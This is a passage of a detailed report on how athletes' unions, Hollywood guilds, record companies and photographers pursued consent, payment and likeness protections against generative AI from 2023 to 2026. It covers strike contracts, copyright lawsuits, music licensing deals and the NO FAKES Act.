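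Something close to what McDonald feared happened in Australia in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *AFL Tells Sportsbet to Stop Using Players in AI-Generated Videos Without Permission* (2026), a summary of a Guardian Australia report. The betting company Sportsbet had posted AI videos of Australian football players to attract customers. In one, a synthetic Lachie Neale accepted an award with lines from a Snoop Dogg speech. The players' union objected, and the league told Sportsbet to stop and to delete the videos. Sportsbet was the league's official gambling partner, so the players needed protection from a company their own league did business with.

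McDonald thought American law was too weak. Under federal trademark law, a player can sue over a false endorsement, but he has to show that consumers are likely to think he endorsed the product, and proving this is complicated and expensive. Nearly a dozen states offered no right of publicity or an uncertain one. McDonald wanted a federal law that let people sue for damages and obtain court orders, while leaving states free to give more protection.

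He also wanted the law to define likeness very broadly, to include names, nicknames, signatures, numbers, voices, images, performances, "playing records" and "performance data". The transcript also has "biological information", although he may have said "biographical". The definition would apply however a company produced the material, including through "massive data aggregation". He supported an exception for contemporaneous news reporting and some other narrow exceptions for free speech.

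McDonald did not want a law limited to AI. The player suffers the same harm whether software made a whole picture or someone used an AI tool to edit a photograph, and a buyer often cannot tell which happened. If the law applied only to AI pictures, he argued, the parties would spend a lot of time in court finding out how the seller had made each one.

Playing records are the most questionable part of his definition. Batting averages are facts about past games, and newspapers have long printed them. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected a fantasy baseball game's use of major league players' records, even against right-of-publicity claims, because the information was already public. In Hart's case, the Third Circuit avoided a conflict with that ruling by pointing out that EA had recreated his appearance as well as used his details.

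If Congress adopted McDonald's definition, the union could try to charge companies that simulate players from their statistics without showing their faces. But a statute cannot override the First Amendment, so the union might still lose in court. McDonald did not say whether he meant to reverse the fantasy baseball decision.

Some of the unions' customers wanted a narrower law. Bijou Mgbojikwe of the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, told the same meeting that a highly realistic digital replica "is a video game character". She asked for a precise definition and more protection for games as a form of expression. The football union already sells licenses to EA and other game makers, so it has an interest in a broad right that keeps them paying, while they have an interest in limiting what they must pay for.

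McDonald also asked that any law protect people's ability to assign their rights, because the union could not sell group licenses without it. This fits a little awkwardly with principle 3 of the coalition's founding text, which calls for consent and payment for specific uses. A player who joins the group program doesn't approve every poster or video game in advance. His union does that for him, which is probably safer than letting a film studio do it, since the union works for the players.

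### A poster of three ballplayers

Suppose a company uses an image generator to make a poster of three current major league players in their team uniforms, and sells it online. The company might need permission from three different rights holders.

Because the poster shows three active players, the company needs a license from MLB Players, Inc. If it removed one of them, it would have to negotiate with the other two individually. A poster of three football players would also require individual deals, because the football union gets involved only when there are at least six players.

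A union license covers the players' faces, names and numbers, but the company would normally need a separate license from the league to use team logos and uniform designs. It could avoid much of this by showing the players in plain clothes, though fewer fans might buy the poster.

If an employee of the company selling the poster uploaded a news photograph and told the software to alter it, or if the generator reproduced a memorized photograph almost unchanged, the company may need a license from the photograph's copyright owner. If the poster resembles no particular photograph, no photographer has a copyright claim against the company.

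Any claim against the AI developer for training on photographs would also belong to the owners of the photographs, not the players, even if every picture showed a player's face. A fan who made the same image only for her own phone would probably not need the union's permission, because she is not selling anything.

### How well a copyright campaign serves athletes

Players seldom own the copyright in footage of their games, which usually belongs to a league, team or broadcaster. If AI developers had to license that footage for training, the owners would receive the money, and players would get a share only if their contracts or labor agreement provided one. The January 2026 campaign's main demand, permission and payment for training, therefore helps athletes less directly than a law about likenesses would.

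Copyright did eventually help the retired hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Jonathan Seiden of Endeavor, a sports and entertainment company, told the USPTO meeting about a fake video in which Gretzky appeared to endorse a sham investment service. Many social media sites and the company that registered the website's name would not remove it unless Gretzky's representatives could prove copyright in the underlying video. They spent weeks finding the original footage, whose copyright belonged to someone else, and the fake came down only after that owner's lawyer sent a complaint.

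Seiden also said that his company's clients, who include actors and musicians as well as athletes, feared that business partners would train AI on their existing performances and images and then generate more content without paying them. This fear brings athletes closer to the coalition's complaint about training. But an athlete who already has a contract with such a partner can try to forbid the practice in that contract.

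Some players own copyrights. Ben Ruiz, a vice president at NFL Players Inc., told Front Office Sports that podcasts and streaming series had made players popular outside football. A player who produces his own podcast may own the recordings and could benefit from a rule requiring developers to license them. Still, according to the filings, the union's licensing income comes mainly from cards, jerseys and video games, which all depend on players' likenesses.

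### What the other unions have said

The football union does not seem to have made any public statement about AI comparable to McDonald's, but it has spoken about likeness in other settings. In a June 2026 statement, the football and men's basketball players' unions praised a Senate bill, the Protect College Sports Act, for guaranteeing name, image and likeness rights to college athletes (NFLPA & NBPA, 2026). The same week, the football union and nine other players' unions signed a statement objecting that the bill limited athletes' pay without collective bargaining (Front Office Sports, 2026). These statements show that the football union cares about likeness rights, but its reasons for opposing unlicensed AI are still only inferred from its income.

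The baseball union, by contrast, more than doubled its lobbying spending, from $363,034 in 2024 to $788,486 in 2025, according to ESPN. It spent more partly because of bills on sports betting and on name, image and likeness, but it was also preparing for a possible lockout, so the increase is weak evidence of a growing interest in AI.

The three founding athletes' unions also work together through the AFL-CIO Sports Council, a group of eight players' associations within the labor federation. In 2025 the council opposed the SCORE Act, a college sports bill, partly because it would let schools block athletes' endorsement deals that conflicted with the schools' own sponsorships. The council's objections appear in AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation That Is A Bad Deal for Athletes*, which does not mention AI.

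The council's membership is weak evidence that the coalition recruited athletes' unions through the AFL-CIO. The men's basketball union sells licenses for trading cards and had supported Hart and Keller, so it had much the same interest in likeness as the other athletes' unions, but it is neither on the council's 2025 list nor a founding member of the coalition. However, the soccer players' union is on the list and was not a founder, and a 2025 list cannot show who was working together in March 2023. SAG-AFTRA seems the most likely recruiter, since its predecessors had supported the same lawsuits, but no public record shows who invited the athletes.

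## What the member groups did about AI on their own, 2023 to 2025

SAG-AFTRA went on strike against the film and television studios in July 2023, four months after it helped launch the coalition. One of its main demands was control over digital replicas. The Writers Guild of America, which had not yet joined the coalition, had been on strike since May. In September the Authors Guild sued OpenAI, and in the summer of 2024 the three largest record companies sued two makers of AI music generators. By the end of 2025, two of the three had licensed music to makers they had sued.

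The groups chose different methods mainly because they had different kinds of power. Unions could stop work, while copyright owners could sue or sell licenses. Self-employed photographers could not strike, and few could afford a federal lawsuit, so their associations relied more on lobbying.

### The writers' and actors' contracts

The writers were on strike for 148 days and returned to work on 27 September 2023. Under their new agreement, text from a chatbot does not count as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and treatments. It does not count as source material either, which protects writers' credit and pay. Someone who adapts a novel usually gets a lesser credit and a lower minimum fee than someone who writes an original script. Without this rule, a studio could have generated a story with a chatbot, then paid a writer only to adapt it.

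A studio must also tell a writer if material it gives her came from AI. It cannot require her to use AI software, though she may use it if the studio agrees.

The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, but the Guild reserved the right to argue later that such training violated the contract or the law.

The actors' strike lasted 118 days, until 9 November 2023. Their agreement's rules on digital replicas depend on how the replica is made. If a studio scans an actor it has hired for a film, it needs her consent, based on a reasonably specific description of what it plans to do. When it uses the replica in that film, it must pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. To use the replica in another film, it must get her consent again and negotiate a price.

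A studio can also build a replica from old footage without the actor taking part. It still needs the actor's consent, but the contract sets no minimum fee, so an actor with little bargaining power may be paid little. The consent rules exempt many ordinary post-production edits, as well as uses such as parody and biography that the First Amendment protects.

Background actors also won a consent rule, and studios cannot use replicas of them to avoid hiring the required minimum number. The union won weaker protections against "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that do not look like any real person. A studio that wants to use one in place of an actor must notify the union and bargain over it, but the union cannot veto it.

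The actors' agreement did not ban training on their performances either. In 2024, the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film library. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, only Lionsgate and those it designates can use the model. The actors and writers who made those films generally had no copyright they could use to stop the deal.

The terms described here are from the 2023 agreements. The writers' agreement was due to expire on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June 2026.

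SAG-AFTRA fought over replicas again when video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025 against companies including Electronic Arts, the publisher that Hart and Keller had sued. The performers won consent and disclosure rules, along with the right to suspend their consent during a strike so that companies couldn't keep generating new dialogue in the strikers' voices.

Journalists bargained over their own employers' use of AI in the newsroom. The NewsGuild's contract at Politico requires the company to give 60 days' notice before it introduces AI that materially affects people's jobs, and to provide human oversight when it uses AI to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken these rules with AI summaries of live political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. At the publisher Ziff Davis, the union won a promise that generative AI would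 not lead to layoffs or cuts in base salary.

These newsroom terms do little about AI training. Politico's owner, Axel Springer, agreed in December 2023 to let OpenAI use articles from its publications. A right to 60 days' notice of new newsroom tools does not let a reporter keep her articles out of such a deal.

### What the groups told the Copyright Office

The U.S. Copyright Office gave the groups a chance to explain what they wanted on AI training when it published *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, a call for comments, on 30 August 2023. The office had received more than 10,000 comments by the December deadline, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Study*.

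The coalition had existed for seven months when its members wrote their comments. The record companies' filing, A2IM and RIAA's *Comments of the American Association of Independent Music*, describes the two associations as signatories to the Human Artistry Campaign and lists its seven principles. Its summary of the principle on likeness covers "professional performers" but omits the athletes mentioned in the original. The AFL-CIO's Department for Professional Employees, another founding member, did not mention the coalition in its comments.

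All of these groups wanted developers to ask permission and pay, but they differed on whose permission was necessary and who should negotiate the price.

#### Whose consent?

The Office asked whether creators who no longer own their copyright should be able to object to AI training on their work. A2IM and RIAA answered that such creators generally cannot sue for infringement. But they said a singer who signed away her rights in return for continuing royalties may count as a "beneficial owner", who can sue over uses the copyright owner did not authorize.

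The exception would help her if a developer copied her album without permission, but not if her label had sold the developer a license, because the label, as the owner, would have authorized the use. The associations did say she should have strong rights over her name, voice and likeness, and asked Congress for a federal law to protect them.

The Department for Professional Employees (DPE), an alliance of 24 unions, spoke for people in the singer's position. Twelve of its unions represent workers in the arts, entertainment and media. *DPE's Response to the U.S. Copyright Office AI Study's Request for Information* (2023) acknowledged that these workers are "not typically the copyright holder". They depend on copyright indirectly, because their contracts entitle them to a share of the money when someone reuses a film or recording. Members of five entertainment unions received more than $2.8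 billion in these payments, called residuals, in 2021.

The Department therefore defended the rights of its members' employers. It opposed an opt-out system partly because its members would have no power to enforce one. But if developers must ask the copyright holder first, the studio or label still decides. An example the Department used to make a point about record-keeping also shows this difficulty. Disney used its own footage of Harrison Ford's earlier movies to make him look younger in the 2023 Indiana Jones film. A company doesn't need a copyright license to use footage it owns, so an actor in that position has to rely on a contract or on likeness law.

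Photographers usually own their copyrights, but this did not always give them control. ASMP surveyed its 6,500 members in September 2023 and reported the answers in *Comments of the American Society of Media Photographers* (2023), which it filed jointly with NANPA, a society of nature photographers. Only 156 members, or about 2.4 percent, replied. Worried members were probably more likely to answer, so the results are only a rough guide to what photographers thought.

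Four of the 156 had an agreement that let an AI company use their pictures for pay. One of them, who supplied photographs to the agency Getty Images, had not really chosen the arrangement. Getty had relied on a derivative works clause in its contract to build an image generator with the chip maker NVIDIA. The photographer expected to be paid by "an opaque formula".

Just 3.2 percent had found their own photographs in training data. This low figure reflects the limits of the search tools more than the amount of copying. One member searched for their name on a website that covers a single large dataset, found several pictures, and then had to search for the others one at a time. Many photographers have hundreds of thousands of images.

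The survey also shows why photographers cared about more than training fees. One studio said it had lost a $100,000 project to AI, and another member described an eyeglasses campaign made entirely with AI, without models, makeup artists or photographers. A license fee for old pictures would not replace that work. However, about a sixth of respondents had used generative AI themselves, mostly for retouching, and one said it saved hundreds of hours.

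#### How much would anyone be paid?

News publishers were among the most willing to sell. The News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents more than 2,200 publishers, said its members were "by and large willing to come to the table". It also had evidence that their articles were worth buying. Its researchers compared several curated datasets used to train language models with Common Crawl, a general collection of web pages. Publishers' material made up a share of the curated datasets that was 5 to almost 100 times as large as its share of Common Crawl.

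Developers gave two reasons why payment would not work. Meta argued that any single work matters so little to a model that a fair royalty would be tiny. The investment firm a16z warned that developers would owe tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In its reply that December, the News/Media Alliance (2023) used a16z's argument against Meta's, since sums that large are hardly negligible.

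The two claims are more compatible than the publishers suggested. If developers paid $10 billion a year for two billion pictures, about the number used to train Stable Diffusion, and divided the money equally, each picture would earn $5 a year. A photographer with 100 pictures in the set would receive $500, and an agency with 10 million would receive $50 million. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that licensing could produce the "worst of both worlds", with costs that only the largest developers could afford and very little money for most creators.

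The publishers' better answer to Meta was that small payments add up over time, as in music streaming. They also noted that licenses can have different prices. But both points favor an owner with a large catalog over someone with a few hundred photographs.

#### Who should negotiate?

Record companies wanted to make their own deals. A2IM and RIAA said that 94 percent of recorded music revenue in the first half of 2023 came from licenses negotiated in the market rather than set by law. They blamed the business's decline from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7 billion a decade later mostly on piracy, and credited voluntary licenses with reviving it. They did not object to voluntary collective licensing and praised Merlin, which negotiates with digital services for independent record companies.

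Individual authors and artists are in a weaker position, since no developer will negotiate with hundreds of thousands of them one by one. In August 2023, the Authors Guild and 11 other groups, including American Photographic Artists and the Graphic Artists Guild, published *Legislative Proposals to Protect the Creative Professions*. It calls for organizations that would sell licenses for many creators at once and distribute the money.

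Antitrust law is one obstacle. If thousands of competing authors agree on a price, a court might treat the agreement as price-fixing. The groups therefore asked Congress to make clear that these licenses were legal. A2IM and RIAA were open to antitrust exemptions that would help small music businesses bargain with large technology companies. The Association of American Publishers thought it was too early to change the law, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

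The groups proposed extended collective licenses for training that had already happened, because developers might not know whose works they had used. The organization selling such a license would set money aside for nonmembers. For example, if it represented 20,000 of 100,000 eligible illustrators and sold a license for $10 million, equal shares would be $100 each. It would pay $2 million to its members and hold $8 million for the others, who could claim their shares later or withdraw from the license.

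Under the proposal, the organizations could also pay people who had created works as employees and so never owned the copyright, which the record companies did not offer. The groups also wanted a new right to control AI output that copies a creator's recognizable style. That right goes well beyond the coalition's seven principles, which cover works, voices and likenesses but not style.

The Department for Professional Employees also wanted collective licensing but did not want a new organization between its members and their employers. It considered unions best placed to run these licenses for their members because they already negotiate and collect residuals. The News/Media Alliance supported voluntary collective licenses mainly as a way for small publishers to sell to developers.

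These plans conflict less than they might seem to. A2IM and RIAA opposed extended collective licensing for recordings, but they accepted that Congress might act in other industries that asked for help or could show that their markets had failed. Illustrators could therefore have their scheme as long as it left out record companies. The Department's plan is harder to reconcile with the record companies' preference for direct deals, because a union that oversees licensing would expect some influence over what the label sells.

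The groups agreed more on the need for training records. A2IM and RIAA proposed letting copyright owners obtain a subpoena from a court clerk if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. A developer that failed to answer would be legally presumed to have copied the work, which would be enough for the owner to file a lawsuit. The News/Media Alliance backed the idea but preferred a general duty to disclose training data.

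#### What the Office made of it

In its May 2025 conclusions on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office found licensing most promising for companies with large, well-organized catalogs, such as record companies, film studios, national news outlets and stock photo agencies. It was less sure about works whose ownership is scattered among many people. It recommended letting licensing markets develop without government intervention and considering extended collective licensing where those markets prove unworkable, according to the summary in AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025).

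The difference also affects lawsuits. The Office considers unlicensed training harder to defend as fair use where a developer could have bought a license, and easier where no workable market exists. A record company can cite its licensing deals, but a self-employed photographer may have none. Collective licenses could therefore help photographers in court as well as bring in some money.

### The Authors Guild against OpenAI

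On 19 September 2023, the Authors Guild and 17 writers, including George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and Jodi Picoult, sued OpenAI in a federal court in New York. They accused the company of copying their novels without permission, including from pirate websites, to train the models behind ChatGPT. They brought the case as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They later added Microsoft as a defendant.

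A class action partly solves the problem the Guild had described to Congress. Few novelists could afford to sue OpenAI alone, and the value of one book to a language model is hard to prove. A judgment or settlement for a class would work a little like an extended collective license for past training, since it would also cover people outside the Guild unless they opted out.

In April 2025 a judicial panel combined the case with similar ones from authors and news publishers, under Judge Sidney Stein in New York. That October, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers can themselves infringe copyright. He held that a jury could find ChatGPT's summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and its ideas for a sequel too similar to the original. He did not decide whether fair use protected OpenAI. The combined suits were still unresolved at the end of 2025. They are separate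 from Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by other authors that settled.

### The record companies against Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York on 24 June 2024. Both startups sell software that generates a complete song, including vocals, from a short written description. The RIAA coordinated and announced the suits. The record companies sought up to $150,000 for each recording copied.

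The record companies did not know exactly which recordings the startups had trained their software on, so they inferred this from its output. With suitable prompts, the software had produced tracks that closely resembled famous recordings such as Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". The companies argued that the software could hardly have done this unless the developers had copied the originals. Suno soon acknowledged that its training data included essentially all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, and argued that fair use allowed this.

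Suno also argued that because the law lets anyone imitate the sound of a record, a generator's tracks may be legal imitations if they consist of newly made sounds. This argument applies only to recordings.

A2IM and RIAA had answered this argument eight months before the suits. They told the Copyright Office that Congress had meant to protect people who record a new performance and invest in the musicians and production themselves. They argued that a generator makes no such recording and only remixes the sounds in its training data. Their argument is weak if the output contains no recognizable piece of any recording. But the dispute over output does not settle the case, because the developers had to copy the recordings to train their software, whatever it later produced.

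The same filing had raised the problem of "stream ripping", or saving a permanent copy of music from a service that only lets users stream it. In September 2025 the record companies added an accusation of stream ripping to their case against Suno, alleging that it had bypassed YouTube's technical protections to obtain songs. Federal law prohibits some ways of bypassing such protections, and a developer might be liable for that even if a court accepted its fair use defense for training.

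Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio.

### The Writers Guild presses the studios

Screenwriters had more difficulty getting the use of their work challenged in court, because the studios own most of the scripts and had not sued anyone over AI. In November 2024, The Atlantic reported that AI developers had trained models on subtitles from more than 53,000 movies and 85,000 television episodes. Subtitles contain nearly all of the dialogue, so the training data included a large amount of Guild members' writing.

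In December 2024, the Writers Guild urged the major studios in a letter to take legal action immediately. Writers of some original scripts keep certain rights, such as the right to publish the script as a book, and the Guild's agreement says that studios hold these rights in trust. The Guild argued that the right to use such scripts for AI training was one of them, and that the studios therefore had a duty to defend it.

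The argument also threatened the studios' own plans. If writers had kept the training rights in their original scripts, a studio would need their consent to license those scripts to an AI company. The Guild had left open the question of who held those rights in 2023, and was now making use of it.

Disney and the film company Universal, which is separate from Universal Music, sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same in September. There is no public evidence that the Guild's letter persuaded them. Their suits mainly concerned pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Batman. Such characters are more valuable to a studio than dialogue, and it doesn't need a writer's cooperation to sue over them.

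### Licenses with the music generators

Universal Music announced a settlement and a license with Udio on 29 October 2025. The two companies planned a subscription service for 2026 where people could remix and generate music but not take it off the platform. Udio almost immediately stopped existing users from downloading their songs, then, after complaints, gave them 48 hours to retrieve old ones. Universal wanted these limits because a generated track that stays on Udio cannot compete with Universal's artists on Spotify.

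Universal said artists could choose whether to take part, and those who did would earn money from training and from the music users made. Warner made a similar agreement with Udio on 19 November, also promising artists and songwriters a choice.

Six days later, Warner licensed its music to Suno. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026 and to let only paying users download songs, with monthly limits. Because Suno, unlike Udio, would still allow downloads, Warner accepted more risk of competition in return for a partnership with the more popular service.

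Warner promised that artists and songwriters would control the use of their "names, images, likenesses, voices, and compositions" in new AI music. The list omits sound recordings, which the label usually owns. An artist could apparently refuse to let Suno's users sing in her voice, but the announcement did not make clear whether she could keep her recordings out of the training data. Under the rule that A2IM and RIAA had described to the Copyright Office, copyright law would probably not let her do so if she had signed the recordings over to Warner.

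Merlin also made a deal with Udio that covered only the member companies that chose to join. The law did not require Merlin to give independent labels this choice. Artists' contracts with their labels determined whether the artists had a choice too.

Musicians still had more choice, at least on paper, than some authors. The academic publisher Wiley expected to earn $44 million from AI licenses and told its authors they could not opt out, according to a news report cited by the U.S. Copyright Office.

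None of the music companies announced royalty rates or explained how they would divide the money. Counting how often users pick a singer's voice is fairly easy, but as A2IM and RIAA had acknowledged in 2023, nobody had a commercial method for measuring how much one recording contributed to a generated song. A label could instead divide payments for training by streams, by number of recordings or equally among the participating artists. Division by streams would favor stars, while equal shares would help lesser-known musicians, as the football union's equal royalty helps reserve linemen.

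## The coalition's work for voice and likeness laws, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, much of the coalition's lobbying in its own name was for voice and likeness laws. Record companies, actors and athletes could all support these laws without first agreeing on who should be paid when work is used to train AI.

### The No AI FRAUD Act and Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the No AI FRAUD Act in January 2024. It would have given everyone a federal property right in their likeness and voice. The coalition backed the bill and, in early February, ran an advertisement for it in USA Today signed by almost 300 artists and other performers.

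The bill was very broad. It covered any imitation or approximation of a person that someone had created or altered, even partly, with digital technology, so a retouched photograph might have counted. Defendants could invoke the First Amendment, but only after being sued. The House never voted on the bill, and Salazar and Dean went on to sponsor the House version of the NO FAKES Act.

Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act in March 2024, and the law took effect on 1 July. It added voices to the state's protection for names and likenesses and lets people sue companies that distribute software made mainly to imitate someone without permission.

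It is hard to establish what part the coalition played in passing the Tennessee law. A photographer working for the coalition covered the signing, and a year later the coalition called the law "groundbreaking", but neither fact shows that it helped pass the law. Many music groups with an interest in Nashville belonged to the coalition and had strong reasons to lobby independently.

### The white paper and the film studios

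In April 2024 the coalition released *Right of Publicity and the First Amendment*, a white paper it had commissioned from the lawyer Joshua Matz. The RIAA cited the paper in a letter to the U.S. Copyright Office on 29 April, the day before a Senate subcommittee hearing on the NO FAKES Act. Given the timing, the coalition probably meant the paper for the debate over that bill.

The dispute was over what the law calls expressive works, such as films and songs. Traditional publicity law mostly covers advertisements and merchandise, while the First Amendment fully protects expressive works. Matz suggested that some people wanted "categorical exemptions for 'expressive' works" in any new law on replicas. An exemption that wide would leave performers with little protection, because a fake song is also an expressive work.

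The Motion Picture Association (MPA), whose members were then Disney, Netflix, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros., thought the paper had misrepresented it. On its behalf, Sheffner (2024) told the Copyright Office in *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 13, 2024* that the MPA wanted exemptions only for certain uses, such as biographical films and satire. A studio that used a replica to replace an actor's performance would still need permission. He acknowledged that performers had legitimate concerns about losing work this way.

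Sheffner argued that a law restricting speech because of its content is presumptively unconstitutional. The government can defend such a law only by showing that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Courts can also strike down an entire law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, so Congress cannot pass a broad ban and leave the exceptions to judges. He added that filmmakers need to know what the law allows before they spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

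At the Office's request he listed the exemptions the studios wanted. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the NO FAKES Act, from June 2026, follows much of the list but is narrower in several places:

| Use of a replica | The MPA's request, May 2024 | The committee's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portraying a real person as himself | Exempt however fictional, unless the maker intends to deceive the audience about his participation and succeeds | Exempt in documentary, historical or biographical portrayals with "some degree of fictionalization", unless the replica creates a false impression that he took part |
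| News and sports broadcasts | Exempt on the same condition, along with uses of political, educational or public-interest value | Exempt if the replica is relevant to the subject, with no general exemption for political or educational value |
| Criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | Exempt | Exempt if "consistent with the public interest" |
| Brief appearances | Exempt | Exempt |
| Uses that a union agreement addresses | Exempt | Not exempt, but a union agreement can replace some of the bill's rules on licenses |

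Suppose a studio makes a drama about a retired quarterback and uses a replica of him in an invented quarrel with his coach. Both versions would probably allow this as long as viewers did not think he had taken part. If the film accidentally gave them that impression, the studio would lose its exemption under the committee's text but not under the MPA's. If the studio cast the replica as an assassin in a spy film, both versions would require his permission.

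The studios were therefore right that they had not asked to exempt every expressive work, but they did want a very wide exemption for portraying real people. The MPA endorsed the bill when its sponsors formally introduced it in July 2024.

Sheffner would have preferred two separate rights, one for actors in films and another for singers' voices in recordings. The bill has a single right with some special rules for music. For example, a studio making a film about a singer's life could not use the biographical exemption to put a synthetic version of the singer's voice on the soundtrack, unless the First Amendment protects that use.

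### How the NO FAKES Act would work

Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act with two colleagues in October 2023. They introduced versions in 2024 and 2025, neither of which passed, and another on 20 May 2026. The coalition endorsed the 2025 version on 9 April, the day the senators introduced it. The details below come from the committee's rewrite, which follows the original text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

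#### Who would own the right

Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorize digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. A replica would have to be new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. It would also have to show that person in a performance they never gave, or materially alter the "fundamental character" of one they did give. A cartoon would not count, nor would a remix that the copyright owner had authorized.

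A living person could license the right but not sell it, and her creditors could not seize it. A valid license would need her signature, a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and a term of no more than 10 years. A child's license could last no more than five years and would need a court's approval. These rules come close to the coalition's founding demand for consent to specific uses. A label could not acquire a singer's digital voice forever in her first recording contract, but it could keep selling a synthetic track made under a valid license after the license expired.

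The limits would not apply to a license governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas, so SAG-AFTRA could negotiate different terms with the studios.

This exception matters even more to the athletes' unions, because football's group licensing depends on assignment. Under the bill, a player could not assign the right to make replicas of him, but he could give his union an exclusive license and let it deal with video game companies. Unless the players' labor agreement covers replicas, that license would expire after 10 years at most and would need a reasonably specific description of the uses, which a standard form might not have. MLB Players, Inc. had asked for a law that protected players' ability to assign their rights, which the bill does not do. The bill also leaves out the nicknames, numbers and playing records the company wanted included. Trading cards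 would hardly be affected, because an ordinary photograph of a player is not a replica.

Record companies did better, because a label with an exclusive recording contract could sue over a replica of its singer without waiting for her to sue. It could act against an imitation of her voice in a car advertisement, for example, which copyright does not let it do. Film studios and sports teams would get no equivalent right.

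A person's heirs would hold the right for 10 years after the person's death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that they had recently made or authorized public use of the person's voice or likeness. Keeping an old recording or film on sale would count as public use, so renewal would be easy for the estates of stars and difficult for most other families. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his heirs could register soon after the law took effect and keep the right until 2047.

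#### Takedowns and damages

The bill targets people who publish unauthorized replicas, not people who make them in private. It also covers companies that distribute tools designed or marketed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of specific people. In general, defendants would be liable only if they knew the replica or tool was unauthorized, or deliberately avoided finding out.

A website that hosts users' uploads would normally become liable only after receiving a notice or court order. Someone who found a fake of herself would send the site a signed notice identifying the material and stating her good-faith belief that no exemption applied. The site could avoid liability by removing the material as soon as practical, then blocking new uploads that matched the material's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. The simplest fingerprints match only identical copies, so a re-edited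 fake might stay up until she sent another notice.

Under this procedure, Wayne Gretzky's representatives could have complained about the use of his face in the fake investment video without first finding the owner of the original footage.

The person who uploaded the material could send a counter-notice explaining why the removal was a mistake and agreeing to be sued in federal court. The counter-notice would need a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary. The site could restore the material after at least 14 days if the complainant had not filed a lawsuit, but the bill would not require it to.

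An individual who broke the law would owe $5,000 for each work containing a replica, and most companies would owe $25,000. A victim who could prove larger losses would receive those instead, plus any additional profits the defendant had made. A site that made no good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules would owe $5,000 for every copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. Courts could also issue injunctions and, for willful violations, award punitive damages. Labeling a fake as AI-generated would not be a defense.

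### Which state laws would survive

MLB Players, Inc. wanted a federal minimum that left states free to give more protection. The film studios wanted federal law to displace state laws on replicas in expressive works. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, also favored one federal rule. Sheffner argued that adding a federal law to existing state laws would make the inconsistencies worse. He did not ask Congress to displace ordinary publicity claims over advertisements and merchandise.

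He cited Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music Group, who had told senators that fighting unauthorized content state by state was "untenable". Kyncl's statement is weaker support for preemption than it seems, because a federal minimum would also solve his problem by letting Warner sue under the same federal law anywhere in the country.

The committee's text would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025, so the ELVIS Act would survive. The sponsors probably chose that date to preserve California's law on replicas of dead performers, which had taken effect a day earlier. States could still pass laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, but they could not add stronger rules on AI songs.

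The coalition accepted the bill's limits on future state laws. In its endorsement, the Human Artistry Campaign praised the 2025 bill for preserving "existing state causes of action", such as the ELVIS Act, and did not ask for states to remain free to go further. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the preemption of future state laws on replicas among the bill's main features.

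Under the bill, states could still strengthen their laws on the use of athletes' likenesses on jerseys and in advertisements, which are not expressive works. They could not pass new laws to help players whose digital doubles appear in video games, because games are expressive works. Claims like those of Ryan Hart and Samuel Keller against Electronic Arts should survive because they rest on older law, but a game company might argue that the bill preserves only state laws specifically about replicas, since its wording on this point is not very clear.

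It is also unclear whether any players' association endorsed the bill in its own name. The coalition claimed support from its members generally, but no separate endorsement from the baseball, football or hockey union is known. MLB Players, Inc. supported a federal law in August 2024, but that was not an endorsement of this bill, and the differences over assignment and preemption give the baseball union reasons to hesitate.

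### The free speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill before the committee's vote in June 2026. Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

The sponsors had already made some concessions. According to Blackburn's office, the 2026 version added an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and the counter-notice to protect speech. Anyone who knowingly made a false complaint would owe at least $25,000, as would anyone who complained without considering the exemptions in good faith.

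These changes answer only part of the objection. Satire is exempt, so a comedian who posted a realistic parody of a senator should win in court. But the website has to decide whether to remove the video before a court rules. Removing it carries no risk under the bill, while a site that leaves it up may owe damages if a court later decides it isn't satire. The bill reduces those damages for a site that reasonably believed the video was not a digital replica, but not for one that recognized a replica and reasonably thought it was satire. Many sites would probably remove the video, and the comedian would then need a notary to request that it be restored.

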